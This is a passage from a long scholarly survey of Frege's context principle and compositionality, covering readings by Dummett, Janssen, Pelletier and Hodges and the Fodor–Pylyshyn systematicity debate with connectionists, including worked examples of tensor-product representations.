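Dummett came to think that Wright expected too much of the principle. He argued that Russell's paradox had refuted it, at least in the form in which Frege used it. He reasoned that if the principle justified introducing names for extensions through Basic Law V, then the contradiction shows that something is wrong with the principle.

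Ebert replies that the principle, as the neo-Fregeans understand it, guarantees that a term refers if it occurs in a suitable true sentence. It never guaranteed that Basic Law V was true, and a contradictory law can't supply such a sentence. The reply succeeds, but the neo-Fregeans still need a way to tell acceptable principles from unacceptable ones, and they can't rely on form, because Hume's Principle and Basic Law V have the same form. Philosophers call this the Bad Company objection, and Ebert acknowledges that it has led to a long debate. He also leaves open whether Dummett's criticism works against Frege himself.

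Dummett's other criticism is that the principle gives number words only a "thin" kind of reference. To find out whether Mont Blanc is over 4,000 metres high, someone has to identify the mountain and measure it, but the waiter can find out whether the number of plates is the number of knives by handling plates and knives, without identifying a number. "The direction of line *a*" also refers in this thin sense, but to say so is only to say that line *a* has a direction. Thin reference is not enough for the platonism Wright wanted, the view that numbers exist independently of minds and language.

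Ebert objects that this is an unjustified step from how people understand a word to what kind of thing it stands for. People understand "neutrino" without perceiving neutrinos, and nobody infers from this that neutrinos depend on human minds. Dummett could answer that physicists have independent evidence for neutrinos. Ebert grants this but thinks platonists may have independent reasons too, such as the belief that mathematical truths could not have been otherwise.

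He also asks what makes thin reference a kind of reference. If something other than perception links number words to numbers, that link may be enough for full reference, but if nothing does, number words may not refer to anything.

These replies show that Dummett has not proved that numbers depend on language, but they don't show that the context principle proves numbers are independent of it. A platonist who appeals to the necessity of mathematics is relying on something other than the context principle. Cariani agrees with Dummett that nothing in the *Foundations* settles whether the reference Frege secured for number words is the full kind or a more modest one.

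### A permission instead of a rule

Cariani has seen journals and conferences reject scores of papers for violating compositionality, but he has never seen anyone complain that a paper violated the context principle. He explains this by saying that nobody can violate the principle, because Frege was describing one way to meet a requirement, not laying down a requirement of its own.

The requirement concerns definitions. Suppose someone with the authority to introduce words declares that "wowee" is to name the largest star in the universe. If there is exactly one largest star, the declaration makes "wowee" refer to it. But to *know* that the definition has succeeded, people need evidence that one star is larger than all the others, which they might get from the laws of physics or by measuring all the stars.

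Frege insisted on such guarantees. In the 1892 essay on sense and reference, he warned that demagogues can easily abuse apparent names like "the will of the people", which have no generally accepted reference. Cariani thinks that in the *Foundations* Frege was answering an opponent who argues that only things people can perceive come with such a guarantee. The opponent concludes that nobody could be entitled to accept a definition of numbers, since nobody can perceive them. The context principle supplies another guarantee, because it also allows a definition if all the identity sentences that contain the new term are meaningful.

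The principle is then like a law that gives citizenship to anyone who has lived in a country for five years. People who became citizens by birth have not broken it. Similarly, people can be sure that "Michelle Obama" refers because they have met her, without violating the context principle. Cariani disagrees here with Dummett, who thought it too crude to suppose that people ever grasp objects before they understand words or thoughts about them.

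Cariani's account explains why Frege offered no general theory of meaning, and it requires less of the principle than Dummett or Wright did. Its weakness is that Frege worded the principle like an order. He promised "never" to ask for the meaning of a word in isolation, and in section 106 he said that one can avoid both the physical and the psychological view of number *only* by keeping to the principle. Cariani admits that his reading cannot be entirely faithful to the text.

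The Caesar problem also makes it doubtful that Frege ever managed to use the permission. The guarantee must cover all identity sentences containing the term, so by Cariani's own standard, Hume's Principle alone does not justify accepting number words.

### What Frege meant by "context"

Frege used "the context of a word" to mean the sentence the word occurs in. Today, "context" often means the whole situation in which somebody speaks, which a listener uses to decide whether "bank" means a financial institution or the side of a river. Frege was not concerned with how listeners resolve ambiguity, which he regarded as a source of mistakes that a logically perfect language would avoid.

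Wittgenstein repeated Frege's principle in the *Philosophical Investigations* and credited him, but he had a wider context in mind. In one of his examples, a builder calls "Slab!" and his assistant brings one. The word works as an order because of the job the two are doing. Nester, in *Word-Meaning and the Context Principle in the Investigations*, argues that Frege's version is open to a charge of circularity and that Wittgenstein's broader one is not. The broader version can also account for "Nice dress", since the dress and the people looking at it are part of the context.

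Charles Travis, a contemporary philosopher of language, goes further: he holds that even a complete sentence does not settle what a speaker has said. In his best-known example, a woman paints the russet leaves of her maple green. She speaks the truth if she says "The leaves are green" to a photographer who wants a green background, but not if she says it to a botanist studying the tree. Travis appeals to the context principle to support his view, but Cariani endorses the Frege scholar Eva Picardi's argument that Travis means more by "context" than Frege did. In 1884 Frege told his readers to keep a complete sentence in view, and he said nothing about who utters it or why.

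Walid Saba extends the principle by holding that a word gets its meaning from *all* the contexts in which it can appear, and he cites Peter Milne's "Frege's Context Principle" (*Mind*, 1986, pp. 491–495). Currie replied to Milne in the same journal with "Milne on the Context Principle" (1987, pp. 543–544). Only secondary accounts are available to check Saba's citation, and they do not establish what Milne or Currie argued.

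Frege's four statements of the principle do not support Saba's claim. Each refers to the context of *a* sentence, not of all sentences. In section 62, Frege even narrowed his task from the many sentences that contain number words to identity sentences.

Dummett's reading of Frege comes close to Saba's claim. He took Frege to hold that a number word has a reference once someone has fixed a sense for every possible sentence containing it. The Caesar problem also arises only for someone who wants to settle, for every object, whether a number is identical with it. But both concern what it takes for a name to refer, and neither implies that the meaning of an ordinary word is the sum of its uses.

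The claim that a word *gets* its meaning from its contexts is metasemantic, and Pelletier could not find it in Frege. It also faces the objection that even the complete set of sentences does not determine what each word means. But Saba may not need so strong a claim. A researcher who studies many sentences to find out what a word means is following Frege's methodological advice, wherever that meaning comes from.

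## Whether the context principle and compositionality can both be true

Philosophers and linguists use the name "Frege's Principle" for two things, as Pelletier showed by collecting dozens of passages. Some, including the linguist Barbara Partee and the logician Jaakko Hintikka, mean compositionality. Pelletier traces this attribution to Rudolf Carnap's *Meaning and Necessity*. Others, including the philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, mean the context principle. Many writers in each group seem unaware of the other. John Haugeland credited Frege with the ideal of "semantic atomism", on which sentences get their meanings from their parts, while Baker and Hacker credited him with ending its influence.

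Pelletier thinks that neither principle deserves to be called "Frege's Principle". He also accuses some Frege scholars of a double standard. Hans Sluga, for instance, doubted that Frege accepted compositionality because Frege never said so, but held that Frege kept the context principle because he never renounced it.

### What Frege would have accepted

Janssen went through Frege's writings in chronological order and concluded that in 1884 Frege would have been "vehemently against" compositionality. Janssen's *Historical mistakes* explains why the two principles conflict if taken literally. Compositionality requires a function that takes the meanings of the parts as inputs, so those meanings must exist outside the sentence, which the context principle forbids.

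The last step of this argument doesn't follow. Compositionality requires the parts of a sentence to have meanings, but not to have them outside sentences. Similarly, a side is always the side of some figure, yet the lengths of a rectangle's sides determine its area. Only the extreme version of the context principle, on which words have no meaning even within a sentence, rules out compositionality, and the evidence that Frege held that version is weak.

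Janssen has a better objection. If compositionality means only that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings its words have *in that sentence*, it is trivially true, because one could assign the whole sentence's meaning to its first half and have the second half add nothing. To be an interesting claim, compositionality must require that a word have the same meaning in different sentences. Janssen denies that Frege accepted this, because Frege thought that words change their reference in reports of what people believe.

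Frege's later remarks about new sentences count against Janssen here. In a draft letter of 1914 to the British mathematician Philip Jourdain, Frege compared "Etna is higher than Vesuvius" with "Etna is in Sicily". He wrote that if the same word occurs in two sentences, we recognise something common to the corresponding thoughts, and that without this, language "in the proper sense" would be impossible. This is close to requiring that a word keep its meaning from sentence to sentence. Janssen replies that Frege never sent the draft, that he wrote it to show that names need senses, and that he mostly avoided speaking of the sense of "Etna" by itself, speaking instead of the part of the thought that corresponds to the name.

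Frege published a similar remark in "Compound Thoughts" (1923). He found it astonishing that a few syllables can express an incalculable number of thoughts, and held that this would be impossible if we could not distinguish parts in a thought that correspond to the parts of a sentence. Janssen points out that Frege starts here from the whole thought and then finds parts in it. Frege also objected to saying that a compound thought comes about when somebody fills the gaps in "not (… and …)", because "a thought does not originate". But compositionality doesn't imply that thoughts come into being, because parts can determine a whole without creating it, as the numbers 2 and 3 determine their sum.

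Pelletier regards the argument from new sentences as one of Frege's main insights, but he doesn't think Frege drew the principle of compositionality from it. Frege said that a thought has parts corresponding to the words. Compositionality is the further claim that those parts and their arrangement determine everything about the thought.

There is also evidence that Frege kept the idea behind the context principle. In a pahe wrote around 1880, he compared the parts of a judgement to atoms, which never occur alone. He later added a footnote saying that the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt had used the same image. Janssen found that the image first appears in the 1893 edition of Wundt's book, so Frege added the footnote at least nine years after the *Foundations*, and he kept the comparison.

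Both ideas predate Frege. In 1870, the German philosopher Adolf Trendelenburg wrote in a single sentence that concepts come from judgements and judgements from concepts. Philosophers in classical India had also discussed the tension between the two ideas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compositionality. Frege's writings don't settle whether he accepted both principles, but there is a clearer answer to whether both can be true.

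### Solving for the meanings of words

Rott (1998), in *Words in Contexts*, compares the apparent circle to the chicken-and-egg problem. His solution relies on the word "only", which appears in the context principle but not in compositionality. According to the context principle, we can determine the meanings of words *only* from larger wholes, whereas according to compositionality, we *can* determine the meanings of sentences from words, which leaves room for other ways of finding out. Rott thinks interpreters can also do so by looking at large patterns in what people say and do, and assuming that the speakers are mostly coherent and rational.

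People can then treat the meanings of some sentences as data, solve for the meanings of the words, and use those to work out new sentences. Stainton puts this as a pair of equations:

whole meaning = part meanings + structure

meaning of one part = whole meaning − (meanings of the other parts + structure)

The plus and minus signs are only shorthand, since meanings aren't numbers. But numbers show how the method works. Suppose a language has two names, worth x and w, and two verbs, worth y and z, and that the value of a sentence is the sum of its two words. A learner hears three sentences and finds that

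x + y = 5, x + z = 7 and w + y = 6.

The first two sentences imply that z is 2 more than y. So the fourth sentence, w + z, must be worth 8, although the learner has never heard it.

Stainton says that anyone who assigns word meanings by the second equation will automatically satisfy the first. That is true of a single sentence, but with several sentences there may be no solution. If the fourth sentence had the value 9, no values for the four words would fit every sentence. When there is a solution, it isn't the only one, because adding 1 to both names and subtracting 1 from both verbs leaves the value of every sentence unchanged. Both problems also arise with real meanings.

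### How to find the meaning of "every"

Janssen uses the word "every" to show how linguists put the method into practice. Someone who considers "every" on its own will probably say that it means ∀x, "for everything". Now take a sentence that contains it. "Every student sleeps" is true if there is no student who is awake, and false otherwise:

∀x (Student(x) → Sleeps(x))

The arrow means "if … then", so the formula says that anything that is a student sleeps. If we take away what "student" and "sleeps" contribute, the arrow is left over as well as ∀x. It can't come from the grammar of the sentence, because "Some student sleeps" has the same grammar and needs "and" (∧) where the other formula has the arrow:

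∃x (Student(x) ∧ Sleeps(x))

So the arrow must be part of what "every" means. What remains of the first formula is a pattern with two gaps, one for each predicate. Logicians write it with the Greek letter lambda, which marks a gap that something else will fill:

every: λP λQ ∀x (P(x) → Q(x))

This is a function that takes two predicate meanings, one after the other. To compute the sentence, first put "student" in place of P and then "sleeps" in place of Q:

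every student: λQ ∀x (Student(x) → Q(x))

every student sleeps: ∀x (Student(x) → Sleeps(x))

The result is the formula we started with. The same function also gives the meaning of sentences we didn't use to find it. Anyone who knows what "cosmonaut" and "yodels" mean can put those meanings in the gaps and work out what "Every cosmonaut yodels" means. The middle line also gives "every student" a meaning, which takes a predicate and yields a truth if the predicate applies to all students. We don't have to suppose that the phrase names some general student.

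In this procedure, the linguist followed the context principle to find the meaning of "every" and compositionality to use it. Michael Dummett, as Pelletier quotes him, similarly held that for Frege sentences come first when we explain what it is for words to have a sense, while words come first when we recognise what a particular sentence means.

### Compositionality as a map

Montague expressed compositionality as m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)), where m assigns meanings to expressions, F is a rule of grammar, and G is the corresponding operation on meanings. Mathematicians call a map like m a homomorphism because it preserves structure. The logarithm is a familiar example, since log(a × b) = log a + log b. Multiplying two numbers and then taking the logarithm gives the same result as taking their logarithms and then adding them. Likewise, in a compositional language, combining the words and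 then looking up the meaning of the sentence gives the same result as looking up the meanings of the words and then combining them.

Because G works only on meanings, compositionality implies that exchanging synonyms such as "sweats" and "perspires" never changes the meaning of the whole. Conversely, if such exchanges never change it, compositionality holds, because one can define G(m(a), m(b)) as the meaning of F(a, b), whichever synonyms one chooses for a and b. The proof assumes that every part of a meaningful expression also has a meaning, and it allows one to exchange several words at once.

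This equivalence helps explain a disagreement about Frege's 1892 essay on sense and reference. Frege argued there that the reference of a sentence is its truth value, because the truth value stays the same when one replaces a part with another that has the same reference. Pelletier calls this about as clear a statement of the exchange principle as one can find. Janssen draws the opposite conclusion, because Frege went on to list exceptions. For example, "Copernicus believed that the planetary orbits are circles" is true, but it becomes false if one replaces "the planetary orbits are circles" with "the Moon is made of cheese", even though both clauses are false. On Frege's account, the clause refers here to its usual sense, as "Madrid" did in the report about John. The exchange principle therefore holds for the reference an expression has where it occurs, which is how Pelletier understands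 it, but fails if each expression must have the same reference everywhere, as Janssen requires.

### When sentences settle the meanings of words

The British logician Wilfrid Hodges proved in 2001 that, under certain conditions, the meanings of sentences determine which words have the same meaning. He returned to the idea in *A context principle* (2017), where he starts with a grammar and the meanings of sentences, then takes a phrase's meaning to be what it contributes to the sentences containing it.

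Westerståhl, in *On the Compositional Extension Problem*, sets out the theorem in detail. Suppose that only sentences have meanings so far. Count two expressions as synonymous if

- replacing one by the other always turns a sentence into another sentence, and
- the two sentences always mean the same.

The theorem says that this way of sorting expressions leaves the original sentence meanings as they were and is compositional for the whole language, provided that three conditions hold:

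- Every expression is part of some sentence.
- If two sentences mean the same, one can replace the other inside a longer sentence without producing nonsense.
- Such a replacement also leaves the meaning of the longer sentence unchanged.

It is also the only way of sorting expressions that makes every distinction the sentences require and no others.

The theorem makes the reconciliation precise, since words get their meanings from sentences and the result is compositional. But its conditions are demanding. English fails the last one if the meaning of a sentence is just its truth value, as the report about Copernicus shows. Sentence meanings must be fine enough to distinguish any two clauses that express different beliefs. The theorem also requires synonyms to fit grammatically into the same sentences. "Jacques is likely to leave" is good English and "Jacques is probable to leave" is not, so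 "likely" and "probable" can't count as synonyms, although they seem to mean much the same.

If the conditions fail, there may be no solution, as with the four sums. Westerståhl gives an abstract example with two rules, α and β, that build longer expressions. In it, a and b are synonyms, α(b) and c are synonyms, and β(α(a)) and β(c) differ in meaning. The expression α(a) has no meaning yet. If it is given one, compositionality requires it to mean the same as α(b), and therefore the same as c. But then β(α(a)) would have to mean the same as β(c), which it doesn't.

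Westerståhl also proved that a linguist can always extend a compositional account of part of a language to the whole language and keep it compositional, as long as the account also gives meanings to the parts of every expression it covers. There are usually many ways to do this.

### A language with six sentences

A very small language shows how much Hodges's theorem settles. It has three names, "Ana", "Ben" and "Cleo", and two predicates, "sleeps" and "sings". A sentence consists of a name and a predicate, and its meaning is its truth value:

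| | sleeps | sings |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | true | false |
| Ben | true | false |
| Cleo | false | true |

The conditions hold. Every word occurs in a sentence, and the requirements about longer sentences can't fail because no sentence is part of another. We solve for a name by reading along its row and for a predicate by reading down its column. In the row for "Cleo", for example, the name makes a false sentence with "sleeps" and a true one with "sings".

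"Ana" and "Ben" have the same row, so exchanging them never changes the truth value of a sentence, and by the theorem they are synonyms. They name different people, but that makes no difference to these six sentences. In a similar case that Janssen mentions, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals, and a method that relies on exchange may give them the same meaning, although nobody thinks they are synonyms. The sentences fix the meanings of words only up to interchangeability, but richer sentences leave fewer words interchangeable. If the language also has "is", meaning "is the same person as", then "Ana is Ana" is true and "Ben is Ana" is false, so the two names are no longer synonyms.

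The table also shows which version of the context principle fits compositionality. The truth of "Ana sleeps" doesn't settle what either word means, since "Ben sleeps" is also true, so one needs the whole row. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry distinguishes the claim that *all* the expressions containing a word together determine its meaning from the stronger claim that *any one* of them does. The stronger claim conflicts with standard theories of intension. "Snow is white or snow is not white" and "Grass is green or grass is not green" are both true in every possible situation, so they have the same intension, and we can't work out from that intension what "snow" means. The weaker claim is compatible with compositionality, because the meanings of words and of the expressions containing them can determine each other. It resembles Walid Saba's version of the principle more than Frege's own.

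### Changing what every word refers to

Even with "is" in the language, the truth values don't show who "Ana" refers to. The right-hand column below moves every name on to the next person and changes the predicates to match:

| Word | Ordinary reference | Changed reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | Ana | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Cleo |
| "Cleo" | Cleo | Ana |
| "sleeps" | applies to Ana and Ben | applies to Ben and Cleo |
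| "sings" | applies to Cleo | applies to Ana |

On the changed interpretation, "sleeps" applies only to Ben and Cleo. "Ana sleeps" is true because "Ana" refers to Ben, and "Cleo sleeps" is false because "Cleo" refers to Ana. All six sentences keep their truth values, as do "Ben is Ana" and "Everyone sleeps", which are false on both interpretations.

This works for any number of people and predicates. Let π be a permutation, a rule that sends each thing to exactly one thing and leaves nothing out. If a name refers to x and a predicate applies to the things in the set S, let the name now refer to π(x) and the predicate apply to the things in π(S), the set that results from moving each member of S by the same rule. Then

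x is in S if and only if π(x) is in π(S).

So no sentence changes its truth value. Making the same change in every possible situation also leaves every sentence's intension unchanged. Adding more sentences of the same kind doesn't help, because the permutation applies to them too.

Kupffer, in *Contextuality as Supervenience*, calls two languages equivalent if they have the same expressions, grammar and sentence meanings, and notes that their words may still differ in meaning. The two columns are an example. He finds Hodges's version of the context principle too weak here and proposes that meaning "supervenes" on contribution, so words can differ in meaning only if they contribute something different. If a word's contribution is just its effect on the meanings of sentences, the two columns do not differ in meaning, and what a word refers to is not part of its meaning.

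Hodges's theorem doesn't contradict any of this, because it is about which expressions are synonyms, and the same expressions are synonyms in both columns. But if "Ana" means Ana, something besides the truth of sentences must connect the name with her, such as the fact that people use it when they point to her.

### Whether compositionality rules anything out

The definition of compositionality allows a great deal. In 1994, Wlodek Zadrozny showed that one can start with *any* assignment of meanings, even one made by lottery, and turn it into a compositional one. Let m(s) be the old meaning of a string of words s, and write s·t for s followed by t. Zadrozny constructed new meanings μ, which are functions, so that

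μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

In the equation on the left, applying the new meaning of s to the new meaning of t gives the new meaning of the whole, so the new meanings are compositional. In the equation on the right, applying the new meaning of s to the string s itself gives back the old meaning, so no information is lost. Janssen had proved a related result in 1983 by changing the grammar rules and leaving the meanings alone.

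Westerståhl gives a simpler way to do what Zadrozny did. The new meaning of an expression is a pair consisting of the expression itself and its old meaning. "Madrid" then means the pair ("Madrid", the city), and "the capital of Spain" means the pair ("the capital of Spain", the city). No two expressions have the same new meaning, so there are no synonyms to exchange, and the exchange principle can't fail. But "sweats" and "perspires" then differ in meaning just because they differ in spelling.

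Some authors have concluded that compositionality is an empty requirement. Westerståhl replies that it is trivial only if we may replace the meanings. His example with α and β shows that if we have to keep some of them, as in Hodges's theorem, there may be no compositional solution. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry similarly concludes that compositionality constrains a theory of language only together with limits on the grammar, on what words may mean and on what complex expressions may mean.

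It also matters which operations may combine the meanings. The entry describes an imaginary language, Crypto-English, which is English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" swap meanings, as do all sentences synonymous with either. Crypto-English passes the exchange test if English does, because sentences that are synonymous in English remain synonymous. But nobody could work out what "Elephants are grey" means in Crypto-English from the words in it. To exclude such languages, many linguists allow only a few operations for combining meanings. David Lewis, for example, favoured a single one, in which one part of a phrase means a function and the other parts supply its inputs. That is how "every" combined with "student" and "sleeps".

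Even formal logic, the model for much of this work, passes the test only if one chooses the meanings or the parts with care. Trueman (2025), in *Determinate Compositionality*, explains the problem with formulas like these, where a stands for Ana:

∀x Loves(a, x) and ∀x Loves(x, a)

The left formula means that Ana loves everyone and the right one that everyone loves Ana, so one may be true and the other false. On the usual account, the variable x temporarily stands for some person. If that person is Ana, "Loves(a, x)" and "Loves(x, a)" have the same value, since both mean that Ana loves herself. Putting ∀x in front of each should then give formulas with the same value, but their values can differ.

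The standard repair is to make the value of an expression a function from all the ways of assigning objects to variables. Trueman objects that a theory of stars and planets should be about stars and planets, not about such functions. He prefers to build on Frege's way of dividing up sentences. Frege got the predicate "Joe loves …" by deleting "Sharon" from "Joe loves Sharon", and he treated "everybody" as a further predicate that takes predicates like this one as input. But the standard definition still makes the meaning of "Joe loves …" depend on the deleted name, so Trueman changes the definition to make the meaning depend only on expressions that appear in the predicate. On his account, first-order logic is compositional, but we find some of its parts by removing words from whole sentences.

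## The argument that understanding requires compositional symbols

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made the most influential attempt to get from the compositionality of language to the machinery that processes it. They were attacking connectionism, the project of explaining the mind by means of neural networks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can understand an unlimited number of sentences, and anyone who understands one sentence also understands others built from the same parts.
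2. Thought has the same features, because to understand a sentence is to think the thought it expresses.
3. The best explanation is that the mind represents thoughts with structured symbols, whose parts keep their meanings in new combinations, and that it processes the symbols according to their structure.
4. A neural network has no such symbols unless it implements a symbolic system.
5. So the mind is a symbolic system, even if the brain that implements it is a neural network.

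This conclusion is about human minds. Anyone who applies it to AI must add that a machine needs the same abilities to understand language, and that it can't get them any other way.

### Unlimited sentences from finite means

Linguists call the ability to understand and produce an unlimited number of sentences "productivity". A brain is finite, so it can't store a separate meaning for every sentence, but it can store words and rules and apply the rules repeatedly. For example, one rule puts "Ben knows that" or "Cleo knows that" in front of a sentence. It turns "Ana sleeps" into "Ben knows that Ana sleeps", then into "Cleo knows that Ben knows that Ana sleeps", and so on without end.

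A person can understand only a finite number of sentences in a lifetime, so a critic can deny that the ability to understand sentences is unlimited. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that the limits come from memory and attention, since people cope better with hard sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, as they do with long sums. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland objected that people can barely follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which nests clauses inside one another. But people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also has nested clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn still expected connectionists to reject the idealization that the ability is unlimited, so they rested their case on systematicity instead.

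Even if productivity is real, it shows only that speakers have some finite procedure for getting from new sentences to their meanings. The procedure need not work on symbols. A slide rule, for example, can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. It does this by adding lengths, and the numerals printed on it are there for the user to read.

### Montague's thesis

Logicians already had procedures of this kind for their own artificial languages. Rudolf Carnap doubted that they would work for ordinary ones, and Gilbert Ryle, who studied everyday usage, rejected the idea that sentence meanings are built from word meanings. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Noam Chomsky broke with both by treating mathematical theories of grammar as theories of ordinary languages. Richard Montague then did the same for meaning, holding that there is "no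 important theoretical difference" between ordinary languages and logicians' artificial ones.

If Montague was right, a programmer can pair each grammar rule with an operation on meanings. Once a program has parsed a sentence, it can then use these operations to compute a formula for it, such as the one for "Every student sleeps" in the previous section. Suppose a database lists Ana and Ben as students but only Ana as asleep. The program checks each student, finds that Ben is not listed as asleep, and returns "false". A new noun or verb requires another dictionary entry and the relevant facts, but no new rule.

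Montague worked out a compositional, logic-based theory of meaning only for fragments of English. His thesis is also about languages, so it doesn't imply that speakers work out meanings this way, or that a machine must. It shows that a symbolic system is one way to get from new sentences to their meanings.

### Systematicity

Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that native speakers never have this kind of gap. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "The girl loves John". Vocabulary is different, since a speaker can easily know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

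A speaker who knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that grammar allows "loves" between any two noun phrases, can form four sentences, including "John loves John". If each sentence were a single unstructured sign, understanding one would not help a speaker understand the others.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that reasoning is systematic too. People who infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" will also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it likely that many animals are also systematic. If so, an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

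The explanation works only if words mean roughly the same thing in each sentence. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" stands for the same relation throughout. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had suggested that a network would represent "coffee" differently depending on whether the coffee was in a can, on a tree or with a man. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if a word's meanings in different sentences are merely similar, nobody has explained why inferences like the one about turtles are valid. Their demand for stable meanings is compatible with the context principle, because linguists can find such meanings by comparing sentences.

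Russin and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows what systematicity can reveal about a speaker. A language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand the whole language, so its compositionality doesn't show which kind of speaker someone is. But if we teach both of them a new name in one sentence, only the first speaker can also understand it with the other nine predicates.

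Evans's test can therefore rule out a memorised list, but it can't show that a speaker who passes uses symbols, because some other mechanism might also reuse what it has learned about the new name. To reach that conclusion, Fodor and Pylyshyn needed a claim about what neural networks lack.

### What counts as a constituent

What networks lack, in their view, is constituents. A representation has constituents only if its parts are themselves representations with meanings. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, spells this out in two conditions. A representation A is a "classical constituent" of a representation B if

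- what A means is part of what B means, and
- A itself occurs in B as one of B's grammatical parts.

"Girl" is a constituent of "John loves the girl" by this definition. "Has a handle" is not a constituent of "cup", even if having a handle is part of what "cup" means, because the word doesn't contain that phrase. A representation spread over many units of a network doesn't necessarily have constituents either, because a pattern of activity in a thousand units may stand for a cup although no part of the pattern stands for anything.

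Fodor and Pylyshyn also required that the structure of a representation affect what the system does with it. They compared two machines that infer A from "A & B". One writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P & Q" appears, it writes P. The other is a small network in which activity in a node labelled "A & B" spreads to a node labelled "A". On the tape, "A" is a piece of "A & B", and the same rule also gets C from "C & D". The node labelled "A & B" has no meaningful parts. Its label is only for people reading the diagram, and changing it would not change how the network behaves. To infer C from "C & D", the network would need more nodes and connections, which it could lack even though it can infer A from "A & B".

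A connectionist might represent "John loves Mary" with three active units, one for John as the one who acts, one for loving and one for Mary as the one acted on. But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then activate the same six units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because no unit represents who is loved or who is hated. More specific units could distinguish the two sentences, but the network would then need about as many units as there are sentences.

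Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore posed a dilemma. If a network lacks constituents, it can be systematic only by accident. If it has them, it implements a symbolic system, which is possible because simple units can be wired to carry out the steps of an ordinary computer. In that case, they argued, the network may show how the brain runs the mind's program, but the program is still symbolic.

Chalmers objects that this argument proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn found no constituents in networks with one unit per concept and extended the result to networks that spread a concept over many units. They never explained why the same reasoning doesn't apply to a network that implements a symbolic system, which everyone agrees has constituents. Chalmers traces the mistake to the assumption that each concept is tied to its own fixed set of units. If the pattern for "John" can vary with John's role in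 the sentence, a network can tell "John loves the girl" from "The girl loves John".

A defender could reply that the argument was always about systems that lack classical constituents, whatever those systems are made of. Chalmers answers that the argument would then assume the point in dispute, that only classical constituents can make a system compositional.

### Smolensky's reply, with two words

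Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes a way to store a structured expression in a network without giving each word its own units. Each word has a list of numbers, and so does each "role", or position a word can occupy. To put a word in a role, one multiplies every number for the word by every number for the role, which gives their tensor product, written ⊗. One then adds up the products for all the words.

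Take "house boat", a boat that people live in, and "boat house", a building for boats. The words are the same and only the order differs. Let

house = (1, 2), boat = (3, 1), first = (1, 1), second = (1, −1).

For "house boat", the calculation is

house ⊗ first = (1, 1, 2, 2)

boat ⊗ second = (3, −3, 1, −1)

sum = (4, −2, 3, 1).

For "boat house", the same method gives (4, 2, 3, −1), so the network can distinguish the two phrases. Four units can hold either result, and each unit's activity depends on both words. For instance, the 4 in "house boat" is 1 from "house" plus 3 from "boat".

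The network can also recover the words. To find the first word of "house boat", it splits the sum into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1), multiplies each pair by the numbers for "first", which are 1 and 1, and adds the products within each pair. This gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing both by 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 gives (1, 2), which is "house". The numbers for "second" give 6 and 2, and halving those gives (3, 1), which is "boat".

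The recovery is exact as long as no role's list can be made by scaling and adding the others. Lists of two numbers allow only two such roles, so adding a third word would make the recovery inexact. A larger network can hold more words.

The example is also a counterexample to a later argument. Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)* gives a short proof that nobody can explain what a neural network does. One of its premises, credited to Fodor and Pylyshyn, is that composition in deep neural networks is irreversible, meaning that the parts can't be recovered from the whole. But a network can store tensor products, which are reversible, though the premise may be true of some networks. One has to examine a given trained network to find out whether it encodes sentences reversibly.

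Smolensky explained in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) that this work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He wanted networks that operate on the whole pattern at once, because he expected networks that merely implemented symbolic systems to be as brittle as the symbolic programs of the time.

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the words in such a pattern are only "imaginary" constituents. The list (1, 2) doesn't occur in (4, −2, 3, 1), so "house" fails Chalmers's second condition, and they held that something absent can't affect what the network does. But Chalmers trained a small network to turn active sentences into passive ones, and it did so without first extracting the words. So some operations that depend on structure don't require classical constituents.

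### Whether symbols guarantee systematicity

*Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* (Hadley, 1996) examines a further objection from Fodor and McLaughlin. They held that, by a law of nature, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Smolensky could wire a network to obey this law, but he could just as easily wire one to break it. They claimed that the law has to hold in a symbolic system because both thoughts have the same parts.

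Smolensky replied that symbolic theorists merely assume systematicity. Hadley thinks this is unfair, because they can appeal to programs that combine symbols, but he agrees that the symbols alone guarantee nothing. Consider this small grammar:

Sentence → Subject + "loves" + Object

Subject → "John"

Object → "the girl"

A fully symbolic system whose sentences have constituents can still produce "John loves the girl" and not "The girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn cited evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage in which subjects and objects have different internal structures. But this is evidence about which grammar children have, and a symbolic system could run a grammar with or without that difference. Hadley argues that if symbolic theorists may assume a suitable program, connectionists may assume suitable connections.

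Symbols still have an advantage, since a grammar with one list of noun phrases is simpler than one with two. This makes systematicity easy to achieve but doesn't guarantee it. The dispute about laws also matters less for AI than for psychology, because a psychologist has to explain why all normal human minds are systematic, while an engineer needs to build only one systematic machine.

### How systematic people are

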